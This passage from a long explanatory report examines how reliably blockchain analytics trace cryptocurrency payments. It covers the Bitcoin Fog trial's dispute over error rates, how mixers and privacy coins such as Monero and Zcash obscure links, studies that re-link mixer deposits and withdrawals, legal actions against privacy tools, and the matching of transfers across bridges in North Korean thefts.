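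The defence had a good argument on error rates. Elizabeth Bisbee, Chainalysis's witness, testified that she was "unaware" of scientific evidence on Reactor's accuracy, according to Atlas21, a Bitcoin news site whose account favours the defence. The site also reports that Chainalysis admitted it had no peer-reviewed publications on the software and no false-positive figures. In a 41-page report for the defence, Jonelle Still of the rival firm CipherTrace called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the prosecution's investigation "massively incomplete". She also pointed out that no standards body oversees analytics companies, Fortune (2024) reported.

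Two other defence experts criticised the results. J.W. Verret, a forensic accountant, said that 19,939 bitcoin of the proceeds were unaccounted for and that no financial evidence showed Sterlingov had run the mixer. Laurent Salat, who develops an open-source tracing tool, found oddities in the Bitcoin Fog cluster. He said one possible explanation was that the government's experts had misdescribed the secret rules behind the cluster, according to The Rage's *US Recommends 30-Year Prison Sentence For Alleged Bitcoin Fog Operator*.

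The government answered largely from experience. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) reports that Luke Scholl, a government expert, argued that analysts validate Reactor's attributions in their daily work. Bisbee, a former Drug Enforcement Administration employee, said that the software had been consistently accurate in many investigations and tended to leave addresses out rather than include wrong ones. Prosecutors also cited a cooperating defendant who had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146 percent of them correct.

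Scholl's and Bisbee's experience is some evidence of reliability, because police would soon stop trusting a tool that regularly sent them to the wrong exchange. But investigators check the links they have reason to follow, which aren't a random sample, and they may never hear about the links they missed.

The parties also disputed the secrecy of Chainalysis's rules. Chainalysis had described them in general terms but withheld the exact thresholds of what it called Heuristic 2, a set of rules based on how particular services behave. It later gave these details to the defence. In an order signed on 30 November 2023 in *United States v. Sterlingov*, Moss, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruled that Sterlingov's lawyers and approved experts could read them but that Sterlingov himself could not. Moss accepted that criminals would change their behaviour if they learned the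 thresholds, which the government said it was still using in serious criminal and national security cases.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions* quotes the order at length. In it, Moss also narrowed the dispute, writing that both sides seemed to agree that the detailed rules had no bearing on whether Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog. The rules concerned how much darknet money had passed through the mixer, and Still had apparently conceded that a substantial portion of its business came from darknet customers. Even a perfect cluster would show only which addresses the mixer used, not who ran it.

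In February 2024 Mastercard, which owns CipherTrace, withdrew the testimony of Still, the defence's main expert on the subject. In a letter to the court, Mastercard called the data she had relied on "unverifiable and unauditable", much the same complaint she had made about Chainalysis. The withdrawal weakened Sterlingov's case but hardly strengthened Chainalysis's, since it suggested that a second analytics firm's data could not be checked either.

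Moss admitted the government's evidence, and in March 2024 the jury convicted Sterlingov on all counts. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction, finding the government's forensic evidence reliable enough to link him to the mixer (Keely, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

The result is important for prosecutors, who can now cite an appeals court when defendants challenge such evidence. But a court can find evidence reliable enough for a jury without knowing how often the software errs. *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, notes that analytics can often trace transactions to a real person, "particularly when combined with other sources of information". In a trial, those other sources may make up for a weak link between addresses, but they don't show how reliable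 the link is on its own.

*Ghost Clusters* appeared more than a year after the trial and partly supports each side. The low false-positive rate it reports fits Bisbee's testimony that Reactor leans towards leaving addresses out. The wide range of coverage it reports fits Still's complaint that the results can be badly incomplete. The paper also shows that researchers can measure a product's accuracy against seized records even when its maker wants to keep the rules secret, so secrecy is not a good reason for having no error rate.

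### What 99.9 percent accuracy leaves out

The cooperating defendant's figure implies about one wrong address in 1,171. It measures precision, the share of the software's attributions that are correct. It does not measure recall, the share of a service's real addresses that the software finds, because a review of clustered addresses can't reveal the ones the software missed.

Tracing software can have high precision, meaning that few of the addresses it links to a service are wrong, and still miss most of the service's addresses. Suppose a service has 10,000 addresses and the software correctly finds 2,454 of them, in line with the lowest result in *Ghost Clusters*. If it also wrongly includes 12 other addresses, its precision is still about 99.5 percent. A firm could truthfully advertise that figure even though its software missed 7,546 addresses, about three-quarters of the service.

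Analytics firms have good reason to prefer missing a true link to reporting a false one. A false link may freeze an innocent customer's account or help to convict the wrong person, and a few such mistakes could ruin a firm's reputation. But this caution also means that they miss cases. Suppose a criminal group uses 10,000 addresses and the software recognises a quarter of them. If somebody in the group pays the technician from an address chosen at random, there is a three in four chance that the software won't flag the payment. Since all four payments in the example came from one address, the software would probably flag all of them or none.

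An incomplete cluster can also harm a defendant, because the missing addresses might show that a service earned less from crime than prosecutors allege, or that somebody else controlled its profits.

Even as a measure of precision, 99.9 percent is a poor guide to the risk to a particular person. In a cluster of 100,000 addresses, that error rate would mean about 85 wrong ones. These might belong to 85 unrelated people or all to one person, whose whole wallet would then appear to be part of a criminal service. Averages over addresses also give most weight to the largest services, which are the easiest to cluster. A firm could be right about nearly every address at a darknet market and still do poorly with the two or three addresses of a bribed employee.

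It also matters who did the checking. A cooperating defendant may know a service's addresses better than anyone, but usually hopes for a lighter sentence. Lubbertsen and colleagues had no such interest. Their result of under 0.5 percent false positives makes a precision of 99 percent or more believable for large services, but the claim has no comparable support for private wallets.

### Tests that would settle the matter

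Seized records could provide a better test of large services if researchers had copies of the analytics firms' clusters from before the seizure. Once police have a service's database, its addresses may be added to the firms' own labels, and the firms then appear to have identified them independently. Several firms could deposit a dated copy of their clusters with a university or court every month. When police next seized a service, researchers would compare its records with the copies made before the seizure and publish the false links and missed addresses for each firm.

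Private wallets need a different test, because police seldom seize enough of them to form a fair sample. Researchers could recruit volunteers to use Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron normally for a year and record their own addresses. Tracing firms would receive one address for each volunteer and return every other address they believed the same person controlled. Researchers would need about 3,000 independent links, all of them correct, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one link in 1,000 is false. Three thousand addresses from a single darknet market would not meet this requirement, because a single decision, right or wrong, might have linked them all.

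If the firms found most of the volunteers' addresses and almost never added a stranger's, investigators could reasonably rely on clusters to pursue small payments as well as large ones. If the firms found few of the addresses, investigators could learn almost nothing from an unlabelled wallet. If they often grouped strangers' addresses together, police should confirm a link with an exchange's records or a seized device before treating the owner as a suspect.

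## Do mixers and privacy coins break the trail?

Clustering works because the ledger shows which address paid which. Mixers hide that connection, and privacy coins such as Monero and Zcash have concealment built into the ledger. Both can stop an investigator from following a payment with certainty, but they usually leave a group of candidates that other evidence may narrow.

### The anonymity set

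The anonymity set is the group of possible senders or recipients among whom an observer cannot identify the true one. Suppose 100 people each put the same sum into a mixer and 100 equal sums come out. An investigator who knows only that one deposit came from a briber must give each output a 1 percent chance of being the bribe. If exchange records and the timing of later payments then rule out 95 outputs, the chance for each of the remaining five rises to 20 percent.

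A 20 percent chance is far too low to justify accusing anyone, since four of the five candidates are innocent. But police can check all five by other means. If exchange records name all five and only one maintains the alarms at a guarded site, the mixer has done little to hide who was paid.

Candidates are rarely equally likely. Suppose the investigator gives one of the five a 60 percent chance and the other four 10 percent each. Mariani, Perešíni and Homoliak (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 22 privacy systems, convert such estimates into an effective number of candidates. They square each probability, add the squares and divide 1 by the total:

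1 / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5

By this measure, the five candidates hide the true one about as well as 2.5 equally likely candidates would. The survey concludes that a mixer's pool size is an unreliable guide to how much privacy its users get.

One user's carelessness also reduces other users' privacy. In an example from *Tutela* (2022), which describes a tool for measuring privacy on Ethereum, a withdrawal could have come from any of three depositors. If an observer links one of those deposits to a different withdrawal, only two candidates remain, and the chance of guessing correctly rises from a third to a half.

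### Custodial mixers and CoinJoin

In a custodial mixer, customers send coins to an operator, who later pays them out of a common pool and keeps a fee. The ledger shows the deposits and payouts but not which payout matches which deposit. The operator must know this for at least a short time, and anyone who seizes or subpoenas the operator's records may learn it too. Customers cannot check whether the operator deletes its records.

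Custodial mixers also leave patterns on the ledger. Mariani and colleagues mention batches of payouts and "peeling chains", in which a large sum shrinks as the service pays one customer after another from it. These patterns can help an analyst recognise a mixer's addresses, but they don't necessarily reveal which customer received which payout.

CoinJoin, which also featured in the laundering after the Binance theft of October 2026, needs no operator to hold the money. Several users build one Bitcoin transaction together. Suppose three users contribute 0.13, 0.18 and 0.25 bitcoin, and each receives 0.10 back at a new address plus change. Ignoring the fee, the transaction has these outputs:

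0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.56

An investigator can match the change by subtraction, because only the user who put in 0.13 should get 0.03 back. Each of the three 0.10 outputs is equally likely to belong to any of the three users. The investigator can also tell from the equal outputs that this is probably a CoinJoin, so the shared-input rule should not apply.

Real rounds are larger and often more complicated. Wasabi Wallet, a CoinJoin program, now allows varying amounts. According to Mariani and colleagues, a few coordinators handle most of its current volume, with tens of users active at the same time. When users later spend several mixed outputs together, they lose some of the privacy they gained. The survey cites measurements of this loss, which ranged from 10 to 50 percent of the nominal anonymity set within the first day. A set of 100 would shrink to between 50 and 90,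 which still leaves too many candidates unless the investigator has other evidence.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, which runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains, replaces the operator with smart contracts. Each contract accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's own coin), so the amounts do not distinguish one deposit from another. The depositor's software generates a secret and sends the contract a mathematical fingerprint of it along with the money. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind some deposit not yet withdrawn, without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays the address the user names.

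No one holds a list that matches deposits to withdrawals, so police cannot subpoena one. But the ledger records the address and time of every deposit and withdrawal, and who paid the network fee. Since a new address has no ether for the fee, third parties called relayers often submit the withdrawal and take a cut.

Tornado Cash hides the payer but leaves a conspicuous entry in the recipient's history. If police start from the technician's wallet, they can see at once that the money came from the mixer, but not who deposited it. If they start from the payer's deposit, any later withdrawal from that pool could be the matching one.

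### What the re-linking studies found

Researchers have tried to match mixer deposits with withdrawals by looking for habits that users show in both. *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020) counted a deposit and a withdrawal as linked if the same address had made both, and also looked for unusual fees that a user had evidently set by hand. With three rules of this kind, it linked 395 withdrawals from Tornado Cash's four ether pools up to April 2020. Of these, 218 came from the 0.1 ETH pool and only seven from the 100 ETH pool.

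Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues (2022), in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, measured how far rules for linking deposits to withdrawals shrink the anonymity set. Their five rules included checks for reused addresses, direct transfers between a depositor and a withdrawer, and deposit addresses that paid the fee for somebody's withdrawal. On average, the rules removed 27 percent of the candidates from Tornado Cash's ether pools. In the 100 ETH pool, they reduced the candidates from 6,433 depositing addresses to about 4,600, which is little help to anyone investigating a single payment. Wang and colleagues say that most users can still stay anonymous.

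Wang and colleagues checked the links against independent signs of common ownership, which makes their test more informative than most. The signs were people receiving free tokens at several addresses and quickly gathering them at one, and transfers of names in a directory that gives Ethereum addresses readable names. The rule based on direct transfers, by far the most productive in these tests, found nearly all the pairs that these signs had identified. But the signs confirmed only 37 to 40 percent of the pairs it flagged. Some of the others may be correct, since the comparison data are incomplete, but police could not treat such a link as proof. A further test used 150 pairs in which one address followed the other on a social site for Ethereum users. People seldom follow themselves, so most of these pairs probably had different owners, but the rules had assigned 34 of them to a single owner.

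A later study, *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), covered more blockchains and reported higher figures. It examined the mixer on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon up to August 2024. Reused addresses and direct transfers linked between 5.1 and 12.6 percent of withdrawals to deposits, depending on the chain. Matching each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal raised the total to 34.7 percent on Ethereum and Polygon and 21.1 percent on BNB Smart Chain.

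The lower range deserves more confidence. Cristodaro and colleagues tested the direct transfers by drawing random groups of addresses 150 times for each chain and counting the transfers within them. They concluded that chance did not explain the number they had found among Tornado Cash users. This supports the rule in general, though two people who do business with each other would also produce a link. In their abstract, they claim similar statistical support for the matches based on timing, but their test covers only the transfers, and they call the timing rule speculative in their discussion. In a busy pool, a withdrawal will always follow a deposit, whether or not the same person made both.

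Railgun, a newer system on Ethereum, lets users deposit any amount and pay one another privately inside the pool. The varying amounts give investigators an extra clue. If someone deposits 3.14159 ETH and an address later withdraws 1.04159 ETH, the shared final digits suggest a connection, as do several deposits that add up to one withdrawal. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues, 2026) combines such clues with timing, reused addresses and earlier dealings between addresses, and narrows 17.65 percent of withdrawals to a single deposit. The paper describes these links as probabilistic and does not try to identify the people behind the addresses.

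For withdrawals more generally, their algorithm for finding amounts that add up reduced anonymity by a median of 3.42 bits. Each bit lost halves the effective number of possible sources, so losing 3.42 bits divides it by about 10.7. A withdrawal with 100,000 equally likely sources would still have the equivalent of about 9,300.

These figures cover all users, including careless ones with nothing to hide. Criminals who steal millions leave fewer links. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 27 thefts from 2020 to 2025 whose proceeds, about $1.1 billion, went into Tornado Cash or Railgun. They tested three of the usual linking rules, including address reuse and direct transfers. Each rule flagged between 0.6 and 1.5 percent of the thieves' addresses, and even the broadest worked in only four of the 27 cases. Fu and colleagues note that the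 rules depend on mistakes that disciplined launderers do not make.

Fu and colleagues therefore built MixGuard, a model that flags transactions that look like laundering instead of matching deposits with withdrawals. It uses the behaviour of addresses and the flow of money before and after the mixer, and it groups transactions that seem to belong to the same theft. In tests on thefts absent from its training data, 95.76 percent of the transactions it flagged were laundering. Fu and colleagues then applied it to Ethereum data from January 2026 and found four incidents involving over $15 million, which they validated.

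This is impressive for large thefts, but the precision would probably fall in everyday use. Laundering made up almost a third of the transactions in the data set, because the comparison data came only from days when the thieves were using the mixers. Even in the smallest theft, the thieves put $145,200, about seven times the technician's whole bribe, into the mixer in 13 deposits. One or two withdrawals to a new wallet would give the model much less data.

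An insider may be more careless than a professional thief, and the rules would help if the technician also sent money directly to the payer's deposit address. But most of the rules rely on matching one person's habits on both sides of the mixer, so they are less useful when the depositor and the recipient are different people with no other dealings on the ledger.

### How Monero hides a payment

Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of a payment by default, so its users do not need a separate mixer. It uses a different method to hide each one.

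Monero's ring signatures hide the sender. A Bitcoin transaction identifies the earlier output it spends, whereas a Monero transaction lists 16 for each input, one real and 15 decoys taken from other people's payments. The signature proves that the sender has the key to one of the 16 without revealing which. If all are equally likely, each has a 6.25 percent chance of being the real one. Tracing the money back through a second payment can produce 256 candidates (16 × 16), and a third raises this to 4,096. Tracing it forward is just as difficult, because an output the technician received will also appear as a decoy in strangers' transactions, and the ledger doesn't show which appearance is the real spend.

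One-time addresses (also called stealth addresses) hide the recipient. The technician can give the payer a single Monero address, from which the payer's wallet calculates a new address for each payment. Only these new addresses appear on the ledger, so a security manager who looked up the technician's Monero address would find nothing, unlike with the USDT address.

RingCT, the third technique, hides the amounts. The ledger records them in a form that conceals them but still lets anyone check that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs plus the fee. An investigator therefore can't search the ledger for a payment of a particular size.

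### Why the old methods against Monero stopped working

Monero was much easier to trace in its early years. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017) described two ways of finding the real input. One relied on payments that some users had sent without decoys, which revealed which outputs they had spent. If a later transaction lists outputs P, Q and R, and P and Q are already known to be spent, R must be the real one. Knowing that may expose another transaction that used R as a decoy. The paper reports that this chain reaction identified the true input in 62 percent of cases in which the sender had used decoys.

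The second method was to guess that the newest output in the list was the real one. People tend to spend money soon after they receive it, but the wallets of the time chose decoys that were too old. The guess was right about 80 percent of the time.

Monero's developers then made decoys compulsory, hid the amounts and changed how wallets choose decoys. In *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018) tested these changes using a new source of evidence, copies split off from the Monero blockchain. After a split, owners can spend an output that predates it on both versions. If the two transactions list different decoys, the real output must appear in both lists. This method identified the real output for only a small share of inputs. They used those known cases to test the older tracing methods on recent transactions, and found that the older methods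 did not do significantly better than random guessing.

Another upgrade in August 2022 raised the number of listed outputs from 11 to 16, as OODA Loop's *Monero hard fork makes hackers’ favorite coin even more private* (2022) reported. Researchers now put more effort into ruling out decoys than into finding the real output directly. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) calls the number of outputs that remain the effective ring size. If a wallet fault or other clue let an analyst rule out eight of the 16, each remaining output would have a 12.5 percent chance of being the real one, up from 6.25 percent.

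The upgrades protect only payments made after them. A Monero payment from 2016 is still on the ledger with its original decoys, and anyone can apply the 2017 methods to it. Researchers may also discover methods that work on payments made today.

Monero's developers plan to replace the 15 decoys that a payment now has with full-chain membership proofs, known as FCMP++. The sender would prove that the real output is somewhere among all the outputs on the blockchain, which COINTURK's *Monero stressnet ile FCMP++ testini başlattı* puts at more than 150 million. The proofs entered a second public test network on 6 May 2026, and no report of a launch on Monero's main network has followed.

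### Zcash's two kinds of payment

Zcash makes concealment optional. Its transparent addresses work much like Bitcoin's, while its shielded addresses use zero-knowledge proofs to hide payment details. How much an investigator can see depends on which type of address the sender and recipient each use.

| Payment | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Transparent to transparent | Sender, recipient and amount |
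| Transparent to shielded | Sender and amount |
| Shielded to transparent | Recipient and amount |
| Shielded to shielded | That a transaction took place, its time and its fee |

A payment from one shielded address to another hides its sender among everyone with funds in the same shielded pool, in principle a far larger group than Monero's 16. Privacy is weakest when money enters or leaves the pool. If 41.73 ZEC (Zcash's coin) enters from a transparent address and 41.72 leaves an hour later, an analyst will suspect a connection. Mariani and colleagues note that such inferences work better when few people use the pool, because fewer other payments fit the pattern.

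The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reports that the upgrade of 5 November 2026 made the coins left in Sprout, the original shielded pool, unspendable. Users who wanted to keep access to their coins had to move them beforehand. Because transfers between pools reveal their amounts, each move left a public record of the sum and time. The record doesn't identify the owner, but an analyst can compare it with later withdrawals.

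### Identification without breaking the cryptography

The re-linking studies of Tornado Cash and Railgun relied on inferences from users' public activity, and none of them broke a zero-knowledge proof. The early work on Monero exploited the way decoys were chosen rather than forging or reversing a signature.

Cryptographic systems sometimes fail. In 2026 developers disclosed a flaw in Orchard, a Zcash shielded pool. Asianet Newsable's *Zcash's Ironwood Upgrade Activates Tomorrow After 60-Day 'Wartime Mode' Sprint* reports that the flaw could have let an attacker create counterfeit coins without detection, and that it went unnoticed for almost four years. The flaw did not let investigators see who had paid whom, but anyone who expects a shielded payment to stay private forever is assuming that nobody will find one that does.

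Police more often bypass the cryptography than break it, for example by using exchange records. Monero's ledger hides the amount and destination of a transfer, but an exchange records how much Monero a customer bought and when the coins left the account. Suppose one exchange's records show that the payer withdrew 60 XMR (Monero's coin) on a Monday, and another's show that the technician deposited 59.9 XMR that Thursday. This does not prove a payment, since other customers may have moved similar sums that week, but together with telephone records or a missing alarm log, it could justify a search.

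A seized phone or laptop can reveal payments that the ledger hides. A Monero wallet has to recognise its own incoming payments, so police who unlock it can read its payment history. A Tornado Cash user has to keep a secret note from the deposit in order to withdraw, and the mixer has a tool that lets depositors prove which withdrawal was theirs. Police who find a saved note might therefore be able to match the deposit to its withdrawal. A payer can also identify the recipient, as when FBI agents posing as foreign buyers paid the navy engineer Jonathan Toebbe in Monero.

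Investigators may also be able to use network data. A wallet has to send its transaction over an internet connection, and the computer that first receives it may record the sender's IP address. Huseynov and colleagues note that relayers and other computers on the Ethereum network could use IP addresses to link users to their Ethereum addresses, although the study used no such data. Mariani and colleagues rated 17 systems and groups of systems and judged none fully resistant to clues from timing or network data. An IP address usually leads to an internet provider's customer, not directly to the person who used the device, and investigators can use it only if somebody recorded it.

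The cryptography hinders these methods indirectly, because it leaves investigators without a starting point. Police can search the technician's phone only if they already suspect the technician. On a transparent ledger, arresting the payer would expose the recipient's address, but with Monero it might expose nothing unless the payer's wallet had kept a record of the payment.

### What the law now allows

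Governments have tried to restrict the tools, their developers and the exchanges that deal in privacy coins. The United States Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which barred Americans from using it. Wang and colleagues found that daily deposits then fell by 83 percent. The contracts kept running, since nobody can switch them off, but new users had fewer others to hide among. After a legal challenge, the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

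The legal position of Tornado Cash's developers is less settled. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to evade sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked to retry him on both, at first proposing October 2026.

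Storm has asked the court to acquit him on all counts. At a hearing in April 2026, his lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary people did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors answered that he had helped money launderers and profited from them. One prosecutor implied that anyone whose funds the mixer had combined with criminal money might also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Judge Katherine Polk Failla did not rule that day.

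A Dutch court had already gone further in May 2024, when it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In the United States, the two founders of Samourai Wallet, which offered CoinJoin transactions, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiracy involving unlicensed money transmission. The law is clearer for people who run custodial mixers and handle customers' money themselves, such as the convicted operator of Bitcoin Fog.

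Exchanges have restricted privacy coins partly to avoid such trouble. Cryptoast's *Malgré la pression des régulateurs, Monero poursuit son adoption* lists Binance, OKX and Kraken among those that have limited or ended trading in Monero. From 10 July 2027, the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will ban exchanges and other crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that allow customers to obscure transactions, including through privacy coins. The ban does not apply to private individuals who hold Monero in a self-held wallet or send it to someone else.

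These restrictions may deter some people from accepting a bribe, because a technician who can't sell Monero at a large exchange will find it harder to turn the bribe into money. But the restrictions also hinder investigators, because a technician who does sell the coins is more likely to do so somewhere that keeps no reliable record of the customer.

### Is using these tools a warning sign?

Banks and exchanges often treat money from a mixer as suspicious, and the thefts give them some reason to. In the study by Fu and colleagues, 27 groups of thieves deposited $1.1 billion into mixers, compared with $1.2 billion from everyone else on the days when the thieves were using them. Known malicious addresses made up a much smaller share of depositors. Wang and colleagues identified 172 that had deposited into Tornado Cash, whose four ether pools had almost 40,000 depositing addresses. Both counts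 are incomplete because they include only crimes that had already been reported.

Lawful users have ordinary reasons to want privacy. Huseynov and colleagues point out that a customer who pays a shop on a public blockchain may reveal their balance and past payments to the shop, which a bank card would not do. The same concern applies to the wages and charitable gifts that Peirce mentioned.

A hypothetical example shows how strong a warning mixer money is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 employees who own cryptocurrency have taken a bribe, and that 20 percent of the bribed employees and 1 percent of the honest ones have received money from a mixer. A search for mixer money would then flag 20 bribed employees and 999 honest ones. About 2 percent of the people flagged would have taken a bribe, compared with 0.1 percent of the whole group. That may justify a closer look at someone who controls the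 alarms at a guarded site, but dismissing anybody on that basis would be unfair.

The warning is also weaker for Monero than for mixers. Mariani and colleagues observe that separate mixing services make their small group of users easy to single out, and that privacy works best as part of everyday transactions. A withdrawal from Tornado Cash, for example, stays permanently visible in the technician's history. Because all Monero payments look alike, the ledger doesn't reveal who chose to be private, and an exchange learns only that a customer has deposited Monero.

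Some developers hope to separate honest users from criminals without exposing either group's payments. Railgun checks deposits against lists of addresses tied to crime, and its users can prove that their money doesn't come from a listed source. But addresses are often added to these lists late. In the three thefts involving Railgun that Fu and colleagues examined, the system had flagged no deposits from 28 of the 37 addresses the thieves used to make them. A bribe paid with lawfully acquired money would be even harder to catch this way.

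## Can funds be followed between blockchains? The North Korean thefts

Mixers and privacy coins hide a payment within one ledger. A launderer can also move funds to a different ledger, for instance by exchanging ether on Ethereum for bitcoin on Bitcoin's blockchain. Neither ledger records the whole exchange, so an investigator who sees the ether leave has to find the matching bitcoin payment among many unrelated ones.

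*Cross-Chain Transaction Identification and Matching*, a survey by Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), puts transfers between blockchains at more than 12 billion dollars a month. The analytics firm Elliptic (2025) estimated that more than 21 billion dollars of criminal and high-risk money had passed through bridges, swap services and decentralised exchanges (programs that trade one token for another on a blockchain) by May 2025. It attributed about 12 percent of this to North Korean thefts.

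### How value moves to another blockchain

Coins cannot leave the blockchain that records them. A bridge takes in value on one blockchain and releases value on another, usually through a smart contract on each side. To move 5,000 USDT from Tron to Ethereum, for example, a user deposits the tokens in the bridge's contract on Tron. Software outside both blockchains confirms the deposit and sends a message to the contract on Ethereum, which pays the amount, minus a fee, to the address the user named.

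Some bridges fund the payout by locking up the deposited tokens and creating substitutes on the other blockchain, some destroy the originals and create new ones, and some pay from a pool of money they already hold on that blockchain. The method matters less to an investigator than whether the two contracts publish anything that connects the deposit with the payout.

A cross-chain swap protocol takes one blockchain's coin and pays out another's, without a customer account. North Korean hackers have repeatedly used THORChain, which connects 13 blockchains and has independent operators running its computers. A user sends in ether and receives bitcoin from THORChain's pools without identifying themselves. The swaps are public, though. Chad Barraford, THORChain's technical co-founder, said its operators have no information that isn't already available to everyone, which he called "a best case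 scenario for investigations", according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026).

Instant exchanges offer similar swaps but keep the link between deposit and payout private. The company gives the user a deposit address, matches the request on its own computers and pays from its own funds, so the two transfers look unrelated on the ledgers. An aggregator searches bridges and swap services for the best rate and may split one deposit between several of them, leaving no single payout to find.

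### Matching a deposit with a payout

Many bridges make it easy to match a deposit with its payout, because their contracts write a unique identifier into the public log of each transfer so that nobody can claim the same deposit twice. If the log of a payout on Ethereum contains the identifier of a deposit on Tron, anyone can pair the two, even after the bridge has closed. Some bridges also run websites where users can look up both halves of a transfer, but these are less dependable. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that compared four bridges' own records with the blockchains and found that the records gave the wrong amount for 9,956 transactions and listed 308 failed transactions as successful. After the bridge Multichain collapsed in 2023, researchers could no longer reproduce studies that relied on its website.

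Without an identifier, analysts compare the ordinary details of the transfers. *CONNECTOR* (2024), which describes a matching tool of that name, looks for a payout in the expected asset, within 30 minutes of the deposit, and with a fee of no more than 3 percent. Suppose someone deposits 5,000 USDT at 14:00, to be paid out in USDT on Ethereum. The payout should be between 4,850 and 5,000 USDT and arrive by 14:30. The bridge's contract on Ethereum makes five payouts at about that time:

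| Time | Payout | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | 4,990 USDT | No, it came before the deposit |
| 14:04 | 4,985 USDT | Yes, with a fee of 0.3 percent |
| 14:09 | 4,700 USDT | No, the fee would be 6 percent |
| 14:16 | 2.1 ETH | No, it is a different asset |
| 14:47 | 4,980 USDT | No, it came too late |

Only the payout at 14:04 fits, so the analyst has a match. If another customer had received 4,960 USDT at 14:20, there would be two candidates. On a busy bridge there could be many more. Suppose it makes 600 USDT payouts an hour and 2 percent of them fall between 4,850 and 5,000. In half an hour, the analyst should expect six unrelated payouts that fit:

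600 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 6

The bridge's published fee can reduce that number. If the bridge always charges 0.3 percent, the analyst can look for a payout of exactly 4,985. An unusual deposit such as 4,973.18 is also easier to match than a round one, because few other customers will have sent the same sum.

Delays make matching harder. People who move tokens from the blockchain Polygon back to Ethereum through one bridge must claim them with a second transaction, which they can make whenever they like. Zheng and colleagues report that the best time window for matching was about 24 minutes for transfers to Polygon and 6.4 days for transfers back. A 6.4-day window rules out very few possible matches.

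Researchers disagree about what to do when several payouts fit. Some take the earliest, some narrow the time window and some score each candidate. Others accept a match only if a single payout fits. This leaves more transfers unmatched, but it is the safest rule when the result might be used to accuse someone.

Many methods also assume that the same address appears on both blockchains, as it often does when people move their own money between Ethereum and similar networks. This assumption fails when somebody uses a bridge to pay another person. However, some bridges include the recipient's address in the public record of the deposit. If whoever paid the technician used one of those bridges, that record would reveal the technician's address.

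### How often matching succeeds

Success in matching transfers across a bridge depends mostly on what data the bridge publishes. Zheng and colleagues report that Jigsaw, a method that used identifiers on ten of its 13 bridges, matched 99.8 percent of about 80 million transactions. CONNECTOR, which had to rely on time, token and fee, matched 95.95 percent. A study of instant exchanges matched between 80.8 and 91.9 percent. The lowest rate was 67.55 percent, for ordinary tokens returning from Polygon to Ethereum, because the log didn't distinguish the bridge's payout from any other transfer.

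These rates aren't directly comparable, since each study chose its own transactions and its own way of checking the answers. A match rate also counts every transfer that was paired with another, whether or not the pairing was correct. The Jigsaw team promised to release its data, but Zheng and colleagues couldn't find a link to it in July 2026, so outsiders can't check the highest figure.

Machine learning helps with bridges that record their transfers in unfamiliar ways. *Track and Trace* (2025) trained a model on known pairs of transactions. It scored 91.75 percent on 12 bridges, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed matches, and did about as well on bridges it had never seen. Language models are less reliable when they choose the pairs themselves. In another study that Zheng and colleagues cite, a system scored 97 percent on the same measure when it used a language model only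 to find the relevant data fields and fixed rules to match them, compared with 71 percent when the model picked the matching transaction directly.

Tracing funds through Solana, another large blockchain, remains difficult. *Heterogeneous Cross-Chain Transaction Tracing for Solana Bridges via Candidate-Set Selective Decision* (2026) explains that tools built to read standard logs fail there because Solana has none. Evidence of a transfer is scattered among accounts, nested instructions and balance changes.

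Small failure rates add up on long routes. Elliptic found that 20 percent of complex cross-chain investigations involved more than ten blockchains. If an analyst has a 95.95 percent chance of matching each transfer, and failures are independent, the chance of matching ten in a row is about 66 percent. At Jigsaw's rate it would be 98 percent, and at the lowest rate 2 percent.

### Bybit, KelpDAO and Bitget

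North Korea's thefts show how well tracing works when the sums are enormous and the whole industry is watching. Reports about them often blur four outcomes: tracing, attribution, freezing and recovery. Investigators have traced stolen money when they know which addresses it reached, and attributed the theft when they know who was responsible. The thief can still spend the money unless someone freezes it, and the owner recovers frozen money only when someone returns it.

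In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, mostly ether, from the exchange Bybit. Within a week, the FBI issued a public notice, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), blaming North Korean hackers whose activity it calls TraderTraitor. The FBI also listed 51 Ethereum addresses and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block money that came from them.

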